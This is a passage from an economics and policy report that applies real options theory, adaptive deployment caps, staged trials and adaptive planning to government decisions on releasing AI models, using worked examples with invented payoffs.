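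AGI Rideout is thus a strategy that robust decision making could test. It addresses conflict between states more than criminal misuse, so it does not directly address vetting. Applied to release, its logic would favour investing in defence, which keeps its value whoever builds the next model. In the invented payoffs used earlier for minimax regret, however, defence alone had a regret of 32 when substitutes spread slowly. A simulation could show whether Rideout has a similar weakness in futures where restrictions would have gained useful time, or where an adversary moves before the new defences are ready.

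Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, makes the related argument that countries better able to absorb AI accidents will gain a competitive edge over time. He uses four intermediate scenarios to explore how different costs from AI risks would affect the net benefits. Four scenarios are enough to show that these costs matter, and a busy official can remember them easily, but they are too few to find the point at which resilience stops being worth its cost or to show which other conditions would move that point. Analysts would have to vary the cost of accidents, the cost of resilience and the speed of rivals together, and test each alternative in the same futures, to find out.

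## Real options and the value of waiting to release

Robust decision making usually compares plans that a government could adopt today, but a government can also put off a decision until it knows more. Real options analysis estimates the value of waiting. A real option is the right, but not the obligation, to take a hard-to-reverse step later. Officials hold such an option until they allow a developer to publish a model's weights.

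### Why a positive expected value is too low a bar

The idea began with a problem about land use. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Arrow and Fisher considered a tract that a government can preserve or develop in each of two periods. Development is irreversible, and the benefits of each use become clearer before the second period. Preserving the land at first therefore lets the government use what it learns to decide whether to develop later. Arrow and Fisher concluded that an efficient policy in such cases will generally restrict the irreversible activity to some extent. Henry reached a similar conclusion the same year.

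Ordinary cost-benefit analysis misses this because it averages too early. It replaces each uncertain benefit with its expected value and then picks the best plan for the average. A government that expects to learn can pick the best plan for whichever future turns up. Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, writes the difference in a form equivalent to

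value of learning = average of the best payoff in each future − best of the average payoffs.

This can't be negative, because a government that learns something useless can ignore it.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck applied similar reasoning to companies in their 1994 book *Investment Under Uncertainty*. A firm can build a widget factory today or wait a year to see whether the price of widgets rises or falls. If it builds today, it loses the option to stay out of the market if the price falls. Dixit and Pindyck count the value of that lost option as part of the cost of the factory, so the expected return has to cover it as well as the cost of construction.

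The OECD chapter *Quasi-option value* notes that delaying a decision gains nothing if nobody can resolve the ignorance that prompted the delay. Evidence on how much it is worth to wait and learn more is thin and mixed. In a study of Costa Rican forests that the chapter describes, the value of learning mattered considerably less than ordinary valuation questions, such as how to count benefits to other countries. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the compensation they wanted for committing before they could learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for the clean-up.

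The rule that irreversibility calls for caution also has exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* finds that the rule holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very reluctant to shift consumption between periods. They may then refuse to give up benefits today to keep a choice open for later.

### A worked release decision

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a new model has a 30% chance of being dangerous. Releasing it gains 100 units if it is safe and loses 200 if it isn't. Immediate release is worth

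0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 200 = 10.

Now suppose that a perfect test exists, but that running it takes long enough to cut the gain from a safe model to 90. The government releases the model if it passes and withholds it if it fails, so waiting is worth

0.7 × 90 + 0.3 × 0 = 63.

Immediate release has a positive expected value, but waiting is better by 53 units because it reduces expected harm by 60 units and expected benefit by only 7.

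Economists measure the value of the option to wait in two easily confused ways. Quasi-option value, which comes from Arrow, Fisher and Henry, is the value of learning for someone who has already decided to wait. A government that waited but learned nothing could then release the model, for 63 − 60 = 3 units, or withhold it, for 0. Learning raises the 3 to 63, so the quasi-option value is 60. Dixit and Pindyck instead subtract the value of the best now-or-never choice (10) from that of the best plan when waiting is possible (63), which gives 53.

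Fisher argued that the measures were equivalent. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, shows that they differ and that each needs its own decision rule. Under the Dixit-Pindyck measure, the government should wait whenever the option value is above zero. Under the quasi-option value measure, it should release immediately only if the expected value of doing so exceeds the quasi-option value plus the value of being able to release later without learning anything. In the example, the government should wait under both rules, because 53 is above zero and 10 is less than 60 + 3. But an analyst who added 60 and 53 together would double-count much of the benefit.

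### When an equivalent model appears anyway

The figure of 63 assumes that a dangerous capability stays out of reach if the government withholds the model. Let *s* be the probability that someone else publishes an equivalent. The test still identifies a dangerous model, but the public suffers the 200 units of harm anyway if an equivalent appears. Waiting is then worth

63 − 0.3 × 200 × *s* = 63 − 60*s*,

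which is more than 10 only while *s* is below 53/60, or about 88%. The quasi-option value falls to 60(1 − *s*), so a perfect test is worthless once spread is certain.

A weaker test lowers the limit. If the test catches only half of dangerous models, the government releases the other half by mistake, at an expected loss of 30 units. Waiting is then worth 33 − 30*s* and is the better choice only while *s* is below about 77%.

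The value of *s* can exceed even a limit of 88% or 77% because it covers the whole period in which the capability would be dangerous, which can be much longer than the test. At Commey's illustrative rate for sophisticated attackers, the chance that they have found a substitute passes 88% after about 27 months. Open-weight models have recently matched closed ones on hacking tasks much faster than that. The example leaves out some points in favour of waiting. A safe equivalent would bring benefits of its own, and harm from a dangerous one would start later than harm from immediate release. Even so, a delay used only for testing may not be worthwhile for hacking capabilities.

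The result changes if defenders use the delay. If they can halve the harm from an equivalent model by the time it appears, waiting with the perfect test is worth 63 − 30*s*.

| Use of the delay | No spread | 50% chance of spread | Certain spread | Waiting beats immediate release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect test | 63 | 33 | 3 | while *s* is below 88% |
| Test that catches half | 33 | 18 | 3 | while *s* is below 77% |
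| Perfect test and defence | 63 | 48 | 33 | always |

If spread is certain, delay without defence is 7 units worse than immediate release, and immediate release leaves no time to build the defence. Delay with defence is 23 units better than immediate release, so the government could spend up to 23 units on the defensive programme before immediate release became the better choice. Delay and defence are economic complements because each makes the other more valuable.

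This applies to defences that take time to build after the capability appears. Existing defences weaken the case for holding a model back. If hospitals and software companies had halved their exposure before the developer finished the model, immediate release would be worth 70 − 30 = 40. Waiting for the perfect test would then gain at most 23 units instead of 53, and nothing once *s* passed about 77%.

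### Learning by waiting

The test in the example finishes on schedule. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, study slower learning, in which time alone gradually reveals whether a technology is safe. In their model, each of an economy's many sectors can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster but may have disastrous uses. If a disaster strikes, some of the sectors that have switched can't switch back, and the damage grows with the technology's power.

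As long as no disaster happens, people become more confident that none will. In the paper's numerical example, the initial chance that the technology is disastrous is 20%, and a disaster that is coming takes 20 years to arrive on average. After *t* quiet years, the remaining chance is

0.2e^(−0.05*t*) / (0.2e^(−0.05*t*) + 0.8),

which is about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40. A sector should switch when

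extra output now > μ × λ × η × lasting loss if it is stuck,

where μ is the current belief that the technology is disastrous, λ is the yearly rate at which a disaster would then strike, and η is the chance that the sector can't switch back. The sectors with the least to lose switch first, and adoption speeds up as confidence grows.

Faster progress can mean that full adoption should take longer. On the best path, full adoption took about 40 years when the new technology raised yearly growth from 2% to 2.6%, and almost 60 when it raised growth to 3.8%. More powerful technology does more damage in a disaster, and when the economy is growing quickly, a short delay sacrifices little output compared with what is still to come. Under Acemoglu and Lensman's formula, with the same values, the faster technology should start spreading earlier, after about 9 years instead of 18, but finish later. If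 potential damage is smaller than the technology's output, faster growth instead justifies faster adoption.

The figures of 40 and 60 years depend too heavily on assumptions to serve as advice about AI. Acemoglu and Lensman got the 20% by doubling a survey estimate of existential risk, assumed that half of the sectors would be stuck after a disaster, and warn that their conclusions depend on such choices. Their planner also controls who adopts the technology, whereas a government facing open-weight developers abroad does not. The earlier example showed how quickly this lack of control reduces the value of waiting.

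Acemoglu and Lensman's treatment of regulation is more directly useful. Companies that bear only part of the damage from a disaster adopt too early. A single tax on all sectors can slow adoption but can't change its order, which may be wrong if the most dangerous uses are also the most profitable. They show that a government can improve on this tax by barring the technology from the most dangerous sectors until the risk has fallen, while leaving the others free to choose. A comparable policy for a hosted model would allow general access and withhold only the functions useful for, say, designing viruses.

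### Learning by use

In Acemoglu and Lensman's model, people learn at the same speed whether or not anyone adopts the technology. Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, argues that their case for delay depends on this assumption. He calls it "lab learning" and contrasts it with learning by doing, in which people discover harm only by using the technology. In his two-period model, the chance of detecting a harmful technology after the first period equals the share of possible users who adopted it in that period.

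His model fits the invented case if the gain of 100 and the loss of 200 are amounts per period and the second period counts at 90%. With the perfect laboratory test, waiting is again worth 63. The other values depend on whether the government can withdraw the AI model.

| First-period policy | Value over both periods |
|---|---|
| Wait for a perfect laboratory test | 63 |
| Release to everyone and withdraw the model if harm appears | 73 |
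| Release to everyone with no means of withdrawal | 19 |
| Release to 59% of users, who can't give the model up, and decide about the rest later | 28 |

With withdrawal, immediate release earns an expected 10 units in the first period, reveals what the model is, and earns 63 in the second. Without it, the harm continues. The 59% is the best share for a government that has no laboratory test and can't take the model back from its first users. Like Manski's shares of users, it is available only for hosted access. (The 59% and the 28 follow from Gans's payoff equations. The January 2024 draft makes an algebra slip when it solves for the best share.)

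Gans summarises how each kind of learning changes early adoption, compared with a world where learning is impossible. An optimist is someone who, before learning anything, expects the benefits to exceed the harm.

| How people learn | Adoption is reversible | Adoption is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By use | Adopt faster | Optimists slow down; pessimists may speed up |
| In the laboratory | No change | Optimists slow down; pessimists don't change |

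Pessimists may speed up because a small trial could show them they were wrong. *Information and the concept of option value* (Hanemann, 1989) likewise found that some conclusions about option value need modifying when partial steps are possible as well as all-or-nothing choices.

For AI, these results favour offering a hosted model first and deciding about its weights later, so that officials can learn from its use while they can still withdraw it. However, in the invented case, releasing a model with the option to withdraw it is better than the laboratory test only if a dangerous model does less than about 233 units of harm before officials act. Closing an account can end a wave of fraud, but an epidemic would continue after access ended. Hosted access also lets rivals distil the model, which makes an equivalent model more likely.

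Which kind of learning is realistic depends on the harm. Gans thinks laboratory testing works when the process under study behaves the same way outside the laboratory, as it often does for drugs and building materials, but works badly when the harm depends on how people respond. *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence*, Economic Policy's summary of his paper, gives job losses as an example of a harm that is hard to assess without real use. With misuse, testers can find out in a laboratory whether a model can break into a network, but only experience will show how many criminals would use it for that.

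In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) model a developer that decides in each period how far to scale up a technology and can never scale it back. The developer learns both from the larger scale and from the passage of time. These can interact, because some side effects become visible only after many people have used a technology for long enough. The developer can therefore learn different things from a month of wide use than from a year of narrow use. It can also benefit from going slower than the rules allow, because this preserves the option to stop if bad news arrives.

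### Developers hold options too

Buhai (2025), in *Real Option AI*, uses options to explain why AI companies have long quiet spells, bursts of small updates and occasional major releases. In his model, a company privately observes the technical state of its product, which drifts and fluctuates at random. The company waits until the state reaches a trigger, then acts. It can pay a small cost for a patch, which is easy to reverse, or a larger cost to pivot to a new architecture, which is harder to reverse. It also chooses how often to publish performance and safety results.

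The model predicts that a company will publish less just before a major release, and that performance will settle around one level after patches and another after pivots. Debt should have little effect on the timing of patches but may distort the timing of pivots. Buhai specifies how researchers could check these predictions against release notes and safety reports, but leaves the data collection and testing to later work.

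Buhai bases his policy proposals on a narrow definition of welfare, the company's value plus the benefit to its customers. He recommends allowing short quiet periods that companies announce in advance, and certifying products whose changes are easy to roll back. The definition leaves out people whom an attacker might harm with the model, so his results don't show whether a government should delay a release. A quiet period might benefit the company and its customers while keeping a hospital from hearing about a new hacking ability in time to prepare. Buhai also uses "reversible" to mean that the company, or a buyer that takes it over, can cheaply change the product's design, not that anyone can recall published weights.

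### When nobody knows the random process

Buhai's calculations require a known rule for how the product's state changes over time. The standard formulas have the same requirement, which makes them awkward under deep uncertainty. Dixit and Pindyck's best-known formula is for a project whose value moves in small, continuous random steps with constant volatility σ. If the interest rate and the yearly income lost by waiting are both *r*, the firm should invest only when the project's value reaches

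β/(β − 1) × cost, where β = ½ + √(¼ + 2*r*/σ²).

With *r* at 4% and volatility at 20% a year, β is 2, so the project has to be worth twice its cost. At 10% volatility the multiple is 1.4, and at 40% it is 3.7. Analysts can estimate volatility for an oil company from a long stock market record, but no such record exists for the net social value of releasing a frontier model. The formula also assumes that value changes smoothly, which rules out sudden jumps like those testers have seen in hacking ability.

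The two-period example makes lighter demands, because it needs only a few probabilities, and officials can solve for the value at which their choice would change. Let *p* be the chance that the model is dangerous. With the perfect test and no defensive programme, waiting is better than immediate release when

*p* > 10/(210 − 200*s*).

If equivalents never appear, waiting is better when *p* is above about 5%. That threshold rises to 9% when *s*, the chance of an equivalent, is 50%, to 20% when *s* is 80%, and to 33% when *s* is 90%. Two officials who put *p* at 15% and 60% should therefore both wait if they agree that *s* is at most 50%. If they agree that *s* is about 90%, the first should release and the second should wait, so a better estimate of *p* would be worth obtaining.

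Some economists have reworked the theory for cases where no single set of probabilities can be relied on. In *Irreversible Investment and Knightian Uncertainty*, Kiyohiko Nishimura and Hiroyuki Ozaki (2007) model a firm that considers many probability distributions possible and judges each plan by the least favourable one. They find that ordinary risk raises the value of an investment opportunity, because the firm can decline to invest when prospects are poor, but that uncertainty about the probabilities lowers it. In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Option Exercise*, Jianjun Miao and Neng Wang (2011) show that uncertainty about the probabilities can delay an irreversible step if it mainly affects the result of acting, or hasten it if it mainly affects the result of waiting.

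The release example shows how this can happen. Suppose officials know only that *p* is between 10% and 60%, and they judge each plan by its worst case. Immediate release is worth −80 at worst. If they are sure that no equivalent will appear, waiting is worth at least 36, so they wait. If *s* could be anything up to 100%, the worst case for waiting is

0.4 × 90 − 0.6 × 200 = −84,

and the cautious rule recommends releasing the model immediately. Uncertainty about spread affects only the plan to wait, so a pessimist counts it entirely against waiting. If defenders can use the delay to halve the harm, the worst case for waiting improves to −24 and the recommendation switches back.

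Koh and Sanguanmoo drop a different assumption, that the government knows how the developer learns and exactly what it wants. They look for the rule that gives the best guarantee without that knowledge, and find that it is a limit on scaling that adjusts as evidence arrives. However, the government and the developer still start from the same probability that the technology is good, and the government still has to know how its own evidence will accumulate. Their result helps a regulator who knows less than the company it regulates, but it doesn't settle a dispute between officials who start from different probabilities.

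The OECD chapter points out that waiting can be useful even when nobody knows the probabilities, because it may reveal them. That is a reason to hold an option, but it doesn't help calculate the option's value.

### Defensive spending as an option

An argument for delaying a model's release can also be used to delay protection against it. Money spent installing patches across thousands of hospitals can't be recovered if the threat never appears, so governments have a reason to wait before spending it. The OECD describes the same tension in climate policy, where waiting avoids unrecoverable spending on emission controls but allows irreversible warming.

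A government can often spend a little now to have the option of expanding quickly later, instead of choosing between full spending and none. For example, it might sign contracts with repair crews in advance, keep a list of the machines that need updating, or maintain a factory that can switch to a new vaccine.

Suppose, with more invented figures, that the full defensive programme costs 12 units now and would save 100 if a dangerous equivalent appeared. With *p* at 30%, its net value is 30*s* − 12. Preparing costs 4 units now and 10 more if the government later sees a dangerous equivalent coming. If the expansion works just as well as the full programme, preparing is worth

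0.3 × *s* × (100 − 10) − 4 = 27*s* − 4,

which is better than spending everything at the start for every value of *s*. But a late start usually leaves some people exposed. If expansion saves only 50 units because attackers get there before many of the repair crews, preparing is worth 12*s* − 4. The full programme is then the better choice when the chance of an equivalent is above about 44%, and neither plan is worth its cost when that chance is below about 33%.

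The better plan therefore depends on whether the government will get enough warning to expand in time. Vaccine factories and contracts with repair crews are worth having ready because nobody can use them fully until the threat is known. Replacing old hospital equipment takes years, so a government that waits for a warning will probably start too late.

In an extension of Koh and Sanguanmoo's model, a harmful technology can become safe over time as people develop remedies, but more slowly at a larger scale. Holding back the technology then gives people time to fix the problem as well as to learn about it.

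Hospitals and DNA suppliers make some of these investments themselves, and they can also choose to wait. *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment*, a forerunner of Dixit and Pindyck's book, suggests that stable and credible policy may do more than tax incentives to encourage investment that companies can't undo. A DNA supplier that expects screening rules to change next year has a good reason not to buy screening equipment this year. A government that leaves the rules vague to keep its own options open may therefore cause the organisations it relies on for defence to delay investing.

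## Caps on deployment that hold up in the worst case

Robust decision making tests strategies that officials already have in mind. Some economists use "robust" to describe designing a rule with the best possible worst-case result across whatever a developer might privately learn or want. Their work is relevant to release restrictions because a developer usually understands its model better than officials do, and officials can't tell how much better.

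### A developer who knows more than the regulator

In *Robust Technology Regulation* (2024, revised November 2025), Koh and Sanguanmoo model one developer and one regulator. The developer chooses the level of a technology, which can stand for research, the number of users or the range of uses, and can never lower it. A higher level is better for society if the technology is beneficial and worse if it is harmful. Both sides start with the same probability that it is beneficial. Both learn as the level rises, but the developer learns at least as much as the regulator. The developer is also more willing to take risks, for example because it bears only part of the harm or, as Koh and Sanguanmoo suggested in a 2024 draft, because it gains more than everyone else if things go well.

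The regulator can tax, subsidise or ban each level of deployment, and change these terms as its own evidence comes in. It judges a rule by the lowest expected result across everything the developer might learn or want. This is less pessimistic than maximin, because the regulator still uses a probability that the technology is beneficial.

Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that an "adaptive sandbox" gives the best guarantee. Under this policy, the developer pays no extra tax up to a limit and may not go past it. The regulator sets the limit at the point where it would stop if it ran the project itself using only its own evidence, and moves the limit as that evidence changes.

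Suppose, with invented numbers, that deploying a model at level *l* gains society 10*l* units if the model is safe and loses 10*l*² if it is dangerous. The chance that it is safe is 80%, and levels run from 0 to 10. The expected value to society is

0.8 × 10*l* − 0.2 × 10*l*² = 8*l* − 2*l*²,

which is highest at level 2, where it equals 8. A developer that counts all of the gains but only half of the harm would choose level 4, where the value to society is 0. The regulator should therefore set the limit at 2.

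No rule can guarantee society an expected value above 8, because the developer might learn nothing beyond what the regulator knows, and then the regulator can't do better than choosing the level itself. The sandbox never yields less than 8. If the developer goes up to the limit, the result is the same as if the regulator had chosen. If it stops earlier, it must have had bad news, and news bad enough to stop the developer would also have stopped the regulator, which is more cautious. For example, if the developer learns at level 1 whether the model is dangerous, it stops there when it is, and the expected value to society rises to 14.

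### Why a little learning can be dangerous

The case for a hard limit rests on what Koh and Sanguanmoo call weak optimism, where the developer grows confident enough to continue but not confident enough for society to want it to continue. This happens easily when harm is rare but severe, because every month without a disaster is mild evidence of safety.

In the example, an unregulated developer that learns nothing more stops at level 4, because it would need to be about 82% sure of safety to go further. If it then runs a weak test that exposes 11% of dangerous models and the test finds nothing, the developer's confidence rises from 80% to 82% and it moves to level 5. More tests like this can take it to level 10, by which time it is about 90% confident. An equally confident regulator would have stopped at level 5. Each step beyond level 4 leaves society 8 units worse off on average, so the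 expected result is −48, compared with 0 if the developer had learned nothing.

A tax can correct the developer's incentives for the evidence available at the start, but not for what the developer learns later. A tax of 4 units per level would at first make the developer stop at level 2, but weakly optimistic evidence could later lead it to go up to level 10.

| Rule | Developer learns nothing more | Developer learns the truth at level 1 | Weak optimism |
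|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 0 | 78 | −48 |
| Tax of 4 per level | 8 | 78 | 0.8 |
| Limit at level 2 | 8 | 14 | 8 |

Raising the tax to 5 would prevent the overshoot, but then the slightest bad news would make the developer stop at level 1 when society would prefer level 2. The guarantee would therefore be no better than about 6.

Small differences in attitudes to risk can matter a great deal. In one of Koh and Sanguanmoo's examples, the regulator has a risk-aversion score of 2. If the developer's score is 1.6, the worst expected result levels off at about −3 as the technology grows, but if the developer's score is 1.4, it has no lower bound.

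The middle column of the table shows that society loses 64 units under a limit when the developer learns the truth early. Koh and Sanguanmoo reply that a regulator that learns quickly will soon raise the limit, while one that learns slowly faces potentially unbounded losses without it. This is persuasive for a fast learner, but for a slow one it assumes that the regulator has little idea how the developer learns. A regulator with good reason to trust the developer's tests might accept the risk of having no limit. A better solution is to let the regulator check the evidence. If it could confirm the developer's discovery at level 1, it could raise the limit to 10 for a safe model, and society would get the full 78 units.

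The guarantee covers uncertainty about the developer but not disagreement about the danger. In the example, an official who puts the chance of safety at 60% would set the limit at level 1, and one who puts it at 92% would choose level 6. The theorem justifies having a limit but doesn't determine where to set it, which is much of what governments disagree about.

### Keeping to the limit

Other rules give the same guarantee as the plain sandbox. They all impose the same limit and charge the developer no more for reaching it than for stopping early. Some also subsidise progress below the limit. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that, as long as these subsidising rules don't switch back and forth between rewarding and penalising progress, they never do better than the plain sandbox, whatever the developer learns, and sometimes do worse.

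A subsidy does damage by weakening a developer's incentive to stop when it learns that its model is dangerous. Suppose the regulator in the example pays the developer 16 units for reaching level 2. If the developer learns at level 1 that its model is dangerous, it would lose 5 units by stopping and 4 by continuing, so it continues. The expected value to society drops from 14 to 8.

A rule is also of little use if everyone expects the regulator to abandon it. Koh and Sanguanmoo call a rule time-consistent if the regulator never reaches a point where some other rule would be at least as good in every case and better in some. The sandbox meets this standard. If a developer stops below the limit, the regulator can infer that the technology has gone far enough and has no reason to offer better terms. The regulator also has no reason to raise the limit for a developer who reaches it and asks for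 a higher one, because it can't tell well-founded confidence from weak optimism.

A regulator who had promised a subsidy would be tempted to cancel it partway, because developers with bad news would then stop sooner. If the number of levels is finite, the sandbox is the only time-consistent rule that gives the best guarantee. Officials should therefore raise a limit because of evidence they can examine, not because a developer says it is confident.

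### Limiting the speed of deployment

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, June 2026) extends the model over several periods, so the developer and the regulator can learn by waiting as well as from use. The best rule now caps deployment in each period. The developer can choose any level up to the current cap, and the regulator adjusts later caps as evidence arrives.

In a simple example, the same invented payoffs apply in each of three periods, with each period counting 10% less than the one before. If the model is dangerous, each period has a 50% chance of an incident that reveals the danger to everyone, whatever the level of deployment.

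| Period, with no incident so far | Chance that the model is safe | Cap if deployment is irreversible | Best level if it is reversible |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 89% | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 94% | 8 | 8 |

After an incident, the cap stays at the level already reached. The early caps are lower when deployment is irreversible because the harm from a dangerous model would then continue in later periods. In the last period the caps are the same whether or not deployment is reversible, because no later decisions remain. A developer that chose to stay at level 1 in the second period could go straight to level 8 in the third, so caution doesn't lower its later cap.

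The proof starts from the same ceiling, which is what the regulator could achieve by controlling deployment itself with its own evidence. A developer may stay below the cap because it is waiting for news, and society loses benefits in the meantime. Koh and Sanguanmoo show that waiting is still good for society, because the developer gives more weight to the lost benefits, relative to the avoided harm, than the regulator does. If waiting is worthwhile for the developer, it is therefore worthwhile for the regulator too. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove this for the final period and then work backwards.

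They also prove that, with a finite number of levels, the speed limit is the only time-consistent rule with the best guarantee. Any other rule with this guarantee must have the same caps but, at some point, reward developers for moving faster while staying under them. Once the regulator reached that point, it would do better to remove the reward. Working back from the last period eliminates every such reward, leaving only the caps.

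### Testing before wide release

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, also favour limits over taxes, but for a different reason. In their model, developers are more optimistic than society about harm to others, and the regulator can't observe how optimistic each one is. Making developers pay for damage after the fact doesn't work well, because an optimist expects to pay little. A tax in advance would have to be higher for optimists, so they would pretend to be pessimists.

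Their solution has two stages. If the expected benefits of release exceed the expected harm, the regulator allows full release at once. Otherwise it limits the developer to a test with some users, then uses the results to approve wide release or order withdrawal. The best size for the test is

*κ* × (*α* × Λ × *N*/*κ*)^(1/(1 − *α*)), up to a maximum of *κ*.

Here *N* is the number of potential users, and *κ* is the number of testers needed to be certain of learning something. The parameter *α*, between 0 and 1, sets how the chance of learning grows with the size of the test. Λ compares the later gain per user from an informed decision with the expected net harm per tester now.

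With invented values of 1,000,000 for *N*, 10,000 for *κ*, 0.5 for *α* and 0.01 for Λ, the regulator should allow 2,500 testers, who together have a 50% chance of producing useful information. Doubling Λ raises the number to 10,000. Developers would choose a larger test than is best for society, so a cap brings all their tests to the right size without the regulator having to know their beliefs.

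This policy is optimal under the regulator's own beliefs, which Guerreiro and colleagues use to measure welfare. If those beliefs are wrong, the same cap could hold back a useful model. Guerreiro and colleagues also assume that the regulator can reverse the test. They treat irreversible release as a special case in which the second period has no weight, so the regulator allows or forbids release according to its expected value. This special case is too limited for open weights, because a developer can run a hosted test before publishing the weights.

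*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) explains when such a trial is useful by comparing the expected losses from two regulatory errors, blocking a safe technology and allowing a dangerous one. The regulator should block the technology immediately (a red light) if wrongly allowing it would be far worse, allow it immediately (a green light) if wrongly blocking it would be far worse, and otherwise wait and monitor (an amber light). How unequal the losses must be to justify an immediate decision depends on how well the available evidence separates safe technologies from dangerous ones.

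Kaivanto uses signal detection theory, which grew out of radar research as a way of deciding whether a noisy reading contains a real signal. In its textbook form, suppose safe models score 0 on average in a danger test and dangerous models score *d*, with the same random spread of 1 around each average. The regulator should block any model that scores above

*d*/2 + ln(*R*)/*d*,

where *R* is the expected cost of wrongly blocking divided by the expected cost of wrongly allowing. If *d* is 2 and *R* is 1, this cutoff blocks 84% of dangerous models and 16% of safe ones. If *R* is 1/100, it blocks almost every dangerous model but also 90% of safe ones, so the test hardly affects the decision.

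A trial with few users and a fixed end date can change that ratio. If it cuts the possible harm a hundredfold without changing the loss from wrongly blocking, *R* returns to 1 and the evidence matters again. Kaivanto warns that this approach has limits for general-purpose AI. A downloadable model is one example, since giving its weights to a few testers may not reduce the possible harm at all.

### How sandboxes have worked

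Regulators already run trials of this kind. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority opened the first regulatory sandbox in 2016, letting financial companies test products under supervision with temporary relief from some rules. More than 70 jurisdictions had adopted the idea by the early 2020s, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes* (2025). Some sandboxes limit the length of the trial, and others limit the number of customers or exclude risky products such as cryptocurrency derivatives.

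The record doesn't show that sandboxes prevent harm. Koh and Sanguanmoo cite an estimate that the British sandbox helped companies raise 15% more capital, but that measures investors' interest, not safety. The law professor Hilary Allen (2025) reviewed ten years of sandboxes and found that financial regulators had come to promote the companies they selected. She warned against rolling back legal protections to help AI thrive. Koh and Sanguanmoo interpret the regulators' favouritism as a hidden subsidy below the limit, which they advise against on the basis of their theorem.

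The EU's AI Act required member states to set up AI sandboxes by August 2026. In May 2026, the European Commission was still working out the details, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026).

Drug trials come closer to the theory. A company tests a new drug on larger and larger groups and can stop at any time, and the regulator can block the next phase. Koh and Sanguanmoo call drugs "transparently learnable" because controlled trials show their effects fairly reliably. They think AI is often opaque, so regulators may have to pay to learn about it instead of waiting for evidence to appear.

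### Applying the theory to staged access and vetting

For a hosted model, the deployment level could be the number of users, the functions they can use, or both. Staged access sets the cap, and vetting provides the evidence for changing it. The theorem requires only that more deployment of a dangerous model is worse, whereas Manski's formula for releasing a model to a share of users requires harm to grow in proportion to the number of users.

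The American order of June 2026 widens access to models in stages that depend largely on the calendar. Trusted partners get a model after the government's testing period of up to 30 days, but the timetable doesn't make wider access depend on what the testers found. An adaptive cap would limit a model to the trusted partners until the testers' evidence justified the next stage, even if that took longer than a month, and would allow wider access to a clearly safe model sooner.

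The theorem also gives regulators a reason not to burden developers within a stage. If a developer needs a fresh approval for every few thousand users, the paperwork slows progress and may stop a useful model early. A regulator would do better to set a few wide stages and test mainly at the boundaries between them.

Developers sometimes stage access voluntarily, as Anthropic did with its limited release of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Guerreiro and colleagues note this example, but in their model a developer sets its own limit too loosely because much of the harm falls on others.

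### When anyone can download the model

The theory allows for irreversibility, since Koh and Sanguanmoo assume it and give the release of model weights as an example. But the theory is hard to apply to publishing weights because publication removes the intermediate levels at which a developer could stop.

A regulator can still treat publication of a model's weights as a single move to the highest deployment level. Suppose that, in the original single-period example, hosted access is capped at level 4 and publishing the weights means level 10. Publication is then better for society than hosted access only if the chance that the model is safe exceeds about 93%. A developer under the regulator's control could offer hosted access in stages and publish the weights once the evidence raised the chance of safety above that threshold.

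The theorems are harder to apply to a developer abroad, because they assume that the regulator controls everyone who can raise the level of deployment. Koh and Sanguanmoo account for a race between companies by treating them as a single, more reckless developer, but that works only if the cap binds every company. They leave international coordination to later work.

Suppose there is a chance *s* that a foreign developer publishes an equivalent model, which takes deployment to level 10 whatever the regulator does. At an 80% chance of safety, that outcome is worth −120 units. If neither developer learns anything more, the expected values are

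8(1 − *s*) − 120*s* with the cap at level 2, and −120*s* with no cap.

The guarantee of 8 no longer holds, but the cap still helps by 8(1 − *s*) units, or 4 units at *s* = 50%. That small advantage would disappear if the cap encouraged the rival to publish, since raising *s* from 50% to just over 53% would make the cap worse than no rule.

The theory is therefore a good guide to hosted models when no rival is about to publish weights with the same capabilities, and to a domestic developer's decision to publish weights that have no equivalent. It gives little reason to cap a model once an equivalent can be downloaded, unless the hosted version is much easier for criminals to use.

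The warning about weak optimism applies to open models even where a cap doesn't. Suppose an open-weight model, if dangerous, has a 5% chance each month of causing a disaster that reveals the danger. Six months without a disaster would raise an official's confidence that the model is safe from 80% to only about 84%. Reaching the 93% standard would take about two years, and a more capable successor might still be dangerous.

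## Plans that change when set triggers are reached

An adaptive cap changes one rule, the permitted level of deployment, as evidence arrives. Flood and water supply planners have built whole plans this way. They take a few cheap steps immediately, list others they might need later, and agree on which observations should trigger each one. A government could plan release restrictions similarly, if it can get enough warning to act.

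### Signposts, triggers and sell-by dates

RAND developed one such method for the US Army around the end of the Cold War, when planners could no longer rely on extrapolating trends. In *Assumption-Based Planning* (Dewar, Builder and colleagues, 1993), planners start with an existing plan and look for assumptions that are both important and vulnerable. An assumption is important if its failure would require significant changes to the plan, and vulnerable if a plausible event could make it false within the planning period. For each of these assumptions, planners choose signposts, which are events or thresholds that show the assumption is weakening. They also choose shaping and hedging actions, as analysts do in robust decision making.

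The American order's early access for trusted partners, for example, helps only if attackers don't get an equivalent model in the meantime. The hacking score of the best open-weight model is a natural signpost. Limits on distillation would be a shaping action, and standby contracts with repair crews would be a hedging action.

*Dynamic adaptive policy pathways* (Haasnoot, Kwakkel and colleagues, 2013) added a way to put policies in sequence. Each policy has a tipping point, the conditions under which it stops meeting its objectives. The date when those conditions arrive is the policy's "sell-by date", which differs between futures. Analysts simulate the policy in many futures to estimate a range for this date, such as 40 to 60 years away, with an average of 50. Haasnoot and colleagues think a roughly right date is enough.

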